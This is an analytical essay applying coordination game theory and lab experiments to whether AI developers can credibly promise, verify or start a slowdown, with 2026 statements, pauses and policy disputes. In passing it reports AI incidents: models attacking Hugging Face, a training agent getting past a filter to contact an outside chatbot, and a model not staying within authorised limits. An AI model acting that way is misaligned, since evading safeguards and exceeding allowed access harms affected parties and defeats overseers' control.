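In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) studied groups of four playing a game like the minimum-effort game. The rewards for coordinating were low at first, and most groups sank to low effort. Effort rose when the experimenters increased the rewards, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When the experimenters later reduced the rewards, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

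By contrast, the groups of 14 to 16 chose the highest effort while it was free, but their effort collapsed when the cost returned. Group size is the most likely reason, since at least one person is much more likely to lose their nerve in a group of fifteen than in a group of four. A temporary reward for restraint might therefore have a lasting effect among four developers but not among fifteen.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs, which usually coordinate well, and added people one or a few at a time until each group had twelve. The newcomers had seen how the group had played so far. Some of these groups kept up a high effort at full size, while groups that started with twelve people did not.

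A pact to slow AI development could grow in the same way, beginning with two developers and admitting others once it had worked for a while. But Weber's pairs could ignore everyone who hadn't joined yet, because the others' choices didn't affect their pay. Two AI developers that held back would still be competing with the developers outside the pact. Growing the pact slowly can therefore work only if restraint is worthwhile for the first two before anyone else joins, for instance because they are far enough ahead.

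It is also hard to tell how much of a group's failure comes from its history. A group may keep choosing hare because its members expect each other to repeat past choices, because it contains more cautious people who would have chosen hare anyway, or both. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past*, tried to separate the two explanations. The difference matters for AI because evidence of a rival's goodwill can change what a leader expects but not how cautious that leader is.

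### Experiments framed as an AI race

Few experiments have put people in an explicit AI race. In one, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. There were at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they tied, each won 50. The table shows what the players earned in each round.

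| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chooses Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

In the terms used earlier, the one-round game is a deadlock. It isn't an assurance game, because Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. It also isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players get 2.0 each and two Safe players get only 1.0.

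At the end of the race, the winner, or both players in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 90% and a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each and two who always choose Unsafe expect about 7, so both would much prefer a safe race. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe once, win the prize with a 10% risk of a setback, and expect about 99 points. So mutual safety is unstable even when the danger is very high, because a tiny lead is worth so much.

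The players chose Unsafe often in all three versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose it less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The players' attitudes to risk, which were measured separately, did not predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did, and when they were behind. The second pattern fits the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, in which the laggard has more reason to race. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in analyses they chose after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

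*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had each of seven language models play the same game against itself and compared the results with the human data.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

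Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, but almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns, which covered 87% of the sequences of play. The human players showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two.

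It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, its choices depended partly on which letter meant Safe. The more capable models may do better, but their choices also depended on the instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

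Language models have also played the plain stag hunt, in tests by Herr and colleagues that Pham and colleagues cite. Reversing the order of the options or swapping the payoffs between the labels changed how often the models chose each option. A model that favors stag in such a test may therefore just be favoring the option listed first.

We would learn little about strategic uncertainty from a model playing against itself, even if it understood the game perfectly. Two copies with the same instructions tend to do the same thing, so they are much less likely than two rival companies to end up with one restraining and the other racing. A setback in the game also hurts only the player who suffers it, so the game leaves out the shared danger that makes the AI race an assurance game in most theoretical models.

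### Do the results apply to AI developers?

The stakes in these experiments were small. A student in the minimum-effort experiments could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours, and those at Brown earned about $34 on average in less than an hour. The experiments by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck suggest that higher stakes would make players more careful, which would hurt cooperation when the threshold is high. But they varied the stakes by only a few cents per round, far less than a company has at stake when its survival is at risk.

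Theory doesn't settle how very high stakes would affect play. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares people who form beliefs about what others will do with people who imitate those who do well. As the stakes grow without limit, the imitators always reach an efficient equilibrium and the belief-formers never do. AI companies learn in both ways, because they try to predict what their rivals will do and copy what has worked for those rivals.

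Using students as subjects may be less of a problem than it seems. The effects that depend most on the structure of the game, such as the difference between pairs and large groups, were strong and appeared repeatedly. Business experience might change how quickly people learn, but trusting fourteen people would still be harder than trusting one. However, if the layout of a screen can change how many students choose stag, we can't use the exact percentage at a given threshold to estimate how likely a developer is to hold back.

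The leading AI developers also start from a different point than the students at Brown, who had no history with one another and chose stag 61% of the time in the first round. The developers have raced for years, so they are more like the large groups that had already failed once, which sank to the lowest effort faster on their second attempt.

The biggest difference between these students and AI developers is probably that the students could read the payoffs from a table and knew that their partners had the same one. A student who hesitated to choose stag never had to wonder whether her partner preferred mutual hare. A developer can't be sure what its rival prefers, so it also needs evidence of that before it holds back.

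## Do promises to slow down if others do give enough assurance?

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they would like everyone to slow down. These statements are a developer's most direct evidence of what its rivals prefer, but they can reassure the developer only if a rival that meant to keep racing would not have said the same.

### What the developers have said

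At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. He added that he had always dreamed of the labs working together scientifically once AGI was close, according to the longer quotation in New Savanna's blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Hassabis and Amodei both said elsewhere at Davos that they would prefer a somewhat slower pace. Amodei thought it very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

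In July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

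Amodei's September essay went further. He proposed slowing down at once and committed Anthropic to one step whatever its rivals did, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared the replies:

- Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.
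- Hassabis called the direction right but made no such promise. He pointed to his own proposal for an industry-funded standards body, which could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.
- Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and did not say about what.

All of these people say they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R above P). Players in a prisoner's dilemma have the same preference, so they would support a rule that made everyone hold back. In an assurance game, a developer would also hold back once its rivals had, even if nobody would punish it for racing (R above T). Chang came closest to asking about this second preference, but Hassabis said only that he would advocate a pause for everyone, which a player in a prisoner's dilemma could also do.

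A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want an enforceable agreement, as Amodei does. So might a player in an assurance game who suspects that the other side has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, interpreted the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

The leaders also mean different things by restraint. Hassabis said yes to a pause, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants development to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop only if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

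### Why a racer would make the same promise

Suppose, though, that the developers really are in an assurance game. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a promise to restrain would still tell the other player nothing. His example has these payoffs:

| | Other restrains | Other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

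Restraining is the better choice only for a player who is at least 87.5% confident that the other will restrain, so a cautious player may well intend to race. Suppose the two players first talk and agree to restrain. A player who intends to race would still make this promise, because racing gets it 8 if the other restrains and only 7 if the other races. A player who intends to restrain would make the same promise, so hearing it shouldn't make either player more confident that the other will restrain.

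The simple model of the AI race has the same feature. A developer that races gains from its rival's restraint by

T − P = (1−q)(W−L)/2

which is positive unless disaster is certain or losing is as good as winning. With W at 1, L at −1 and q at 15%, persuading the rival to stop is worth 0.85 to a racing developer. If defeat is as bad as disaster (L = −9), it is worth 4.25.

In this model, a developer that trusts a false promise and restrains alone loses P − S, and the liar gains the same amount. Greater fear of defeat therefore makes a developer need more confidence in its rival and also gives the rival more reason to mislead it.

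Another weakness of a promise to slow down *if others do* is that Alder and Birch can both make it and keep racing without breaking it, since neither has seen the other slow down. Such promises are compatible with both mutual restraint and mutual racing, and nobody can catch a developer breaking one until another developer has slowed down.

### Two kinds of credible promise

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took up Aumann's argument in *Cheap Talk* (1996), a survey of what people can achieve with statements that are non-binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. They call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. A promise to show restraint has neither property in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Aumann's game it is self-committing without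 being self-signalling.

Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's point seriously but still expect talk to help a good deal in a stag hunt. The case for this is clearest when the speaker is undecided. If Alder announces that it will hold back and expects Birch to believe it, holding back becomes Alder's best choice, and Birch can work this out. Aumann's objection is strongest against a speaker who has already decided. Gary Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) tested this in the laboratory and found that messages did much more to bring players to the better equilibrium when senders spoke before choosing than when they had already chosen.

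AI developers look more like people who have already chosen, because they sign contracts for computing power years ahead and plan their training runs long before anyone asks them about a slowdown. But they choose again with every new model, so a statement made between models might come early enough to affect the next choice.

Promises would also be more credible if a racer gained nothing from its rival's restraint, like the hare hunters in Skyrms's stag hunt. In the AI race, this would mean that the loser is nearly as well off as the winner (L close to W).

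Baliga and Sjöström's result on messages is a little more encouraging. In their arming game, talk can prevent some races, but the toughest governments still pretend to favor restraint.

### Rules for when a rival races

Companies have also written down what they will do if a rival races, and these rules are in some ways more believable than the promises to slow down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

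Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Both rules describe a player for whom racing is the better reply to racing (P above S). Publishing them won neither company admiration, so there is little reason to suspect that they were for show. A rival can learn from them that careless racing may bring more of the same, but almost nothing about how the companies would respond if it stopped. OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless, but doesn't oblige it to tighten them or slow down when a rival is careful.

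### What a sacrifice would have to cost

Aumann's argument is about promises that involve no sacrifice. A promise backed by a sacrifice can be informative if the sacrifice is so large that a developer planning to race would not make it just to deceive the others.

Suppose Alder is worried, with a q of 15%, and would restrain if Birch did. An unworried developer, with a q of 5%, would race whatever Birch did. Either can convince Birch to hold back by making some sacrifice. The table shows how large a sacrifice would be worthwhile for each, in the units of the simple model.

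| Payoff from defeat (L) | Most an unworried racer would pay | Most a worried developer would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| −5 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
| −9 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

If L is −1, a sacrifice of 1.2 proves that Alder is worried, because the racer wouldn't give up that much to deceive Birch, but a sacrifice of 0.5 proves nothing. The range of sacrifices that only the worried developer would make shrinks as defeat gets worse, and disappears if defeat is as bad as disaster. This assumes that both would lose the same amount by making the sacrifice. A delay spent on safety work should hurt a worried developer less, since it values the work, so real delays can be somewhat more informative than the table implies.

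Evidence can also build up. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 5% chance that Alder means to hold back, and needs 63% confidence before holding back itself. If Alder makes a promise that every racer would also make, Birch's estimate stays at 5%. If Alder then does something that a sincere developer would certainly do but only one racer in five would, the estimate rises to 21%. It reaches 57% after two such actions and 87% after three, if the actions are independent evidence. A single pause would therefore do little to reassure a rival that has watched Alder race for years.

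### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI lost training time by pausing. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

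On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India, and said it would resume only with more safeguards. Reuters reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

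These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes some dangers seriously, but rather weak evidence that it would hold back a model that worked. Dropping a release is expensive, and a company that cared only about speed might have taken the risk. Still, a carmaker that recalls cars with faulty brakes isn't offering to compete less, and OpenAI couldn't have sold models that broke into other people's computers, however determined it was to race.

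The same goes for Anthropic's measures in August. The company halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier simulated training environments for several weeks. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, so it had its own reasons to stop.

Anthropic's postponement of the first training stage of its next model is harder to explain away, since Amodei says no incident caused it. Training is to start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse,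 according to Freedom Bunker, which quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial".

Rivals also have reasons to discount the delay. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which makes up for some of the lost time. It released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month as the announcement, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted. And rivals have only Anthropic's word that it ever planned to start in November. Moving more than a hundred people is more convincing, because they know what they were working on before, and some will eventually work for rivals.

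Of the conduct in 2026, the delay and the staff transfers come closest to a sacrifice that a racer wouldn't make. Whether a six-week delay is enough depends on how much the company lost by waiting, which outsiders can only guess. The blogger thezvi judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

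### Evaluators, the White House accord and the law

A sacrifice reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. In 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this example to argue that promises about the pace of AI are also hard to check, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

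Amodei's answer to this problem is embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Under his plan they would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. This is a real concession, because a company that planned to cheat would not want witnesses who could publish. The evaluators could tell everyone else whether a developer had slowed down, though they would not make it do so.

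Critics doubt that evaluators are independent of the developers they evaluate. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns that much from a client has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The White House accord, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no limit on pace, so a company could comply fully and still race as hard as before. Signing it is therefore almost no evidence that a company would hold back. The outside auditors it calls for might matter later, if companies made promises about speed that the auditors could verify.

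One reason developers make such loose promises is that firmer ones risk violating American competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that prosecutors or competitors could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the risk grows with the degree of commitment. A lab that decides for itself whether to pause faces little risk, because there is no agreement to prosecute. Looser promises are therefore safer legally, but they are also easier to break.

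Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, or for legislation, to begin giving people confidence in its safety (quoted in The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). He was talking about safety and monitoring standards, which each company can adopt on its own. A shared limit on speed is harder because each company would want to know that the others had accepted it too.

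### Do the calls serve the companies that make them?

Many commentators think the companies are asking for a slowdown because they would profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay. The New Indian Express columnist cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The American Conservative's writer expects that the kind of rules Amodei wants would crush start-ups that can't afford to comply. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

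Events since then have given the sceptics more reason for doubt. Anthropic's share sale on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and Amodei's second essay followed eleven days later. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because of AI safety concerns. But International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that his finance chief had already told employees a listing could come as early as 2027, so Altman may not have given up much.

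The sceptics' suspicion that the companies want a cartel is reasonable, but it doesn't show which game the developers are in. Members of a cartel earn more if all of them hold back, but each earns even more by quietly breaking the agreement. That is a prisoner's dilemma, so a cartel would want the government to enforce its limits. A developer that was sincerely afraid, but unsure of its rivals, might ask for the same law. A company with either motive could have written what Amodei wrote in November, as quoted by UA.News: "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law."

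Before there is a law, a company hoping to form a cartel has no reason to cut its own output first, but a sincere developer might do so to convince the others. Anthropic's delay therefore counts somewhat against the cartel reading, to the extent that Anthropic lost something by it.

Asking for a law has also become riskier for a company that doesn't want one. While Congress was unwilling to regulate AI, any company could call for strict rules with little danger of getting them. But Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a law, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei might now get the 60- to 90-day waiting period he has asked Congress to impose, though Trump could still veto a bill. His request is therefore better evidence that he wants the rule than it would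 have been a year earlier.

### What rivals did next

On September 13, Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay. Between mid-October and November 18, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis may still have been sincere. He had promised nothing, he doesn't run Google, and someone who wants a slowdown only if others join will keep releasing models until they do. But Anthropic and OpenAI can't distinguish these releases from those of a company that never meant to slow down.

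OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These limits would restrain some future system, so OpenAI could propose them without delaying anything it was working on in December.

Amodei's September call for American restraint did not reassure Beijing. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The proposal gave some grounds for this view, because Amodei wanted both to slow down and to tighten controls on chips for China. A Chinese developer that planned to race could have asked for the reverse, with its own chip supply secure and its American rivals slowing down.

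## Can one developer start a pause alone?

A developer that doesn't trust its rivals' promises can still stop first and see who follows. The simple model leaves this out, because in it both developers choose at the same time. If one chooses first and the other sees that choice, the result can be very different.

### Going first

This example returns to Alder and Birch, with W at 1, L at −5, D at −9 and both estimates of q at 15%. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

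| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alder restrains** | 0, 0 | −5.60, −0.50 |
| **Alder races** | −0.50, −5.60 | −3.05, −3.05 |

If they choose at the same time, each needs to be 84% sure of the other before it holds back. Now let Alder choose first, in full view of Birch. If Alder pauses, Birch gets 0 by following and −0.50 by racing, so it follows. If Alder races, Birch gets −3.05 by racing and −5.60 by holding back, so it races too. Alder can work this out, which leaves it a choice between 0 and −3.05, and it pauses. (Birch could threaten to race whatever Alder did, but carrying out the threat against a paused Alder would cost Birch 0.50.)

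Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner proved a version of this for any number of players in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, firms decide one after another whether to switch to a new technical standard, which benefits a firm only if others switch too. If everyone knows that every firm prefers a complete switch, the last firm will switch once the others have, so the firm before it can safely switch, and so on back to the first.

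In Douglas Gale's *Dynamic Coordination Games* (1995), each player also chooses when to move and can't undo the move. The faster the players can respond to one another, the less they delay, because whoever moves first is alone only briefly. Developers can end a pause, but that shouldn't worry Birch if Alder has the payoffs above, since Alder would lose 0.50 by resuming while Birch held back.

### If the follower might not follow

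All of this requires Alder to know what Birch prefers. Farrell and Saloner found that without such knowledge, firms can stay with an old standard that all of them would like to leave, because each is willing to switch only if another firm goes first.

Suppose Alder expects Birch to race unless Alder pauses, and isn't sure Birch would follow a pause. Pausing first gets Alder 0 if Birch follows and −5.60 if it doesn't, while racing gets −3.05. Pausing is better if the chance that Birch follows is above 2.55/5.60, or about 46%. This is much lower than the 84% needed when both choose at once, because a first pause that persuades Birch improves Alder's payoff by 3.05, from −3.05 to 0. When both choose at once, Alder's pause can't influence Birch, and if Birch holds back, pausing gets Alder only 0.50 more than racing.

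A company considering pausing first would find mixed evidence about whether others would follow. Hassabis has said that he would probably advocate a pause if everyone else paused. But when the commentator Roon wrote that he would likely press a "magic button" for a coordinated global slowdown, Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, replied with a meme. According to the podcaster Shapira, in *Special Report*, it showed someone pointing a rifle at a person in a Pause AI hat. A meme isn't company policy, but a rival who saw it would hardly think Google more likely to follow.

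Companies may also copy one another for reasons unrelated to assurance. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Competition for recruits could spread a testing standard this way, but it seems less likely to spread a pause, which might drive away more recruits than it attracted. thezvi says that Anthropic's speed also encourages others to race.

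### Resuming if nobody follows

So far we have assumed that a lone pause lasts for the whole race. Suppose Alder notices within a tenth of the race that Birch has kept going, and resumes. If the lone-restraint loss shrinks in proportion, it falls from 2.55 to 0.255. Against a rival that has already decided whether to pause, Alder's threshold then drops from 84% to 34%, since 0.255/(0.50 + 0.255) ≈ 0.34.

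| Share of the race before Alder resumes | Confidence needed if Birch has already decided | Confidence needed if Birch decides after seeing the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 84% | 46% |
| Half | 72% | 29% |
| A quarter | 56% | 17% |
| A tenth | 34% | 8% |
| A twentieth | 20% | 4% |

A developer that saw only a 5% chance of persuading its rival to pause should still try if it could detect failure within about the first 6% of the race, or six to seven weeks of a two-year race.

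Alder's threat to resume can also make Birch prefer to pause. Suppose Birch puts q at 5%, which gives it the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it would race against a rival that stayed paused. Racing alone is worth 0.50 to Birch, and mutual racing is worth −2.35. If Alder resumes after a tenth of the race, racing gives Birch 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × (−2.35), or about −2.07, while following Alder's pause gives it 0. Birch therefore follows, even though its q is too low for an assurance game. Skyrms's Trigger strategy works in the same way.

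A pause that ends when nobody follows therefore demands less of the rival. Birch only has to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, as the heads of the leading companies say they do. A rival in deadlock, which prefers mutual racing, would still race. Alder's threat to resume racing also weakens towards the end, because when too little time is left for Alder to notice cheating, Birch can cheat without consequences.

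The assumption that the loss shrinks in proportion may be too optimistic. If AI systems speed up the work on their successors, a small early lead can grow. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and the best researchers, and some of these won't come back when training resumes. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, similarly argues that the whole industry's progress depends on a surge of investment and would be difficult to restart if a pause broke the momentum.

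A country that is ahead may lose less by pausing alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy proven methods and learn from American models. When the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power would probably shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. This argument doesn't apply to two companies that are level with each other.

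Some proposals deliberately make a pause hard to undo. In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested that, for perhaps ten years, chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. If one country did this alone, nobody could doubt that it had stopped, but it would risk nearly the whole loss from pausing while others continued.

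### What verification adds

Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a tiny chance of misreading the first move can destroy the advantage of going first. If Birch is certain that Alder will race, it will dismiss any report of a pause as a mistake and race. Alder then has no reason to pause, so mutual racing is an equilibrium again. (Mutual restraint remains one too.)

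This depends on Birch being completely certain beforehand. If Birch sees even a 5% chance that Alder would pause, a reliable enough report can change its mind. Suppose an inspector reports correctly 90% of the time, whether or not Alder has paused. After a report of a pause, Birch is only 32% sure that Alder has paused. With 97% accuracy it is 63% sure, which is just enough for it to pause too if L is −1. A greater fear of losing also requires a more accurate inspector, one who is right 99% of the time if L is −5 and 99.4% if L is −9.

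Verification also lets the developer that paused see whether its rival has followed, which makes the quick return to racing possible. Both sides therefore need access to each other. With access to Alder, Birch can worry less about Alder's motives. A pause that lowers Alder's payoff by only 0.255 is weak evidence of those motives, since an unworried racer with an L of −5 would give up as much as 2.85 to deceive Birch. But being deceived would do Birch little harm if it would see Alder resume within weeks and could then resume too.

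Anthropic's postponed training run falls well short of this standard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company will see the day training starts. The one piece of harder evidence for the postponement is the company's share prospectus, filed on October 26. It already said that Anthropic had chosen to delay a new frontier model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The newsletter takes this as evidence that Anthropic did delay something, but a rival would also need to know when the delay ended.

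thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published a measure of its base models' perplexity (how well they predict text) over time and suggested using it to help pace frontier development. If outsiders could check such a figure, rivals could use it to compare their progress. On its own, it would show progress only after a company had trained a model.

### Small steps

Two developers can also divide a pause into small steps, with each taking its next step only after the other has matched its last. Each step risks only a small loss, and each match is evidence that the other developer is sincere. In the earlier example, three actions, each of which only one racer in five would take, raised Birch's estimate of Alder's sincerity from 5% to 87%. Small steps are easier to fake, so Birch would need to see more of them. If half of all racers would match each step, it would take seven matches to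 reach 87%.

A developer that wanted to race could match every step and cheat at the end, but by then it would gain only what was left of the race. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its research is about the right size for a first step. Rivals could match it and propose a longer one. However, Anthropic exempts safety work and, as Tech Trenches notes, decides for itself what counts.

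Unilateral pauses in nuclear testing have both succeeded and failed. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either, and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty two months later. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing regardless of what the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 18 months. Both superpowers could detect most of each other's tests, so the other side's preferences probably mattered more than verification. Kennedy also had an easier task, because the two governments were already negotiating and his offer still allowed underground tests.

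### The dispute over SURA

In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous were divided over this question. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop regardless of what others do, and that worried employees must quit. As he defines it, SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

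Earlier in the year, Alexander had written *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten in which a supporter of a treaty with China repeatedly explains that it isn't a unilateral pause. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter says, and promises to criticise anyone who does. In "Against SURA", Alexander criticises people who he thinks do want a unilateral pause.

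His preferences are those of an assurance game. In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies that care most about safety second. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He compares surrendering to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or asking a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

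Alexander's fallback is "Plan C", in which the careful companies build as large a lead as possible and then use it to do safety work at the critical moment. If they stop now, they will have no lead to use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a mutual pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C.

But thezvi thinks reasonable forms of stopping help, because people who resign and raise the alarm make a mutual pause more likely and racing uses up time. He also denies that SURA is a consensus, because few people want companies to stop with no fallback. And he rejects the argument that it is fine to build something that might kill everyone because somebody else would build it anyway.

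The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a different kind of pause. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research too. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, move people to safety work and products, and resume training if others didn't pause in response. Since Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for a continuing race, his objections mostly don't apply to this proposal.

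Letting a company define its own pause makes it easier to start, but harder for a rival to know what would count as following. Irving wants the company to work with others to strengthen the definition over time.

### What the disagreement is about

The calculation below treats whether rivals would follow a pause separately from how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to win the race, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the careful developer pauses permanently and the careless one doesn't follow, the careless one is certain to win. If the careless one does follow, there is no disaster. The table shows how likely the careless developer must be to follow for the pause to reduce the risk of disaster.

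| Risk from the careful developer's system, compared with its rival's | Permanent pause | Pause that ends after a tenth of the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 9% |
| A quarter | 38% | 6% |
| Half | 25% | 3% |
| The same | any chance | any chance |

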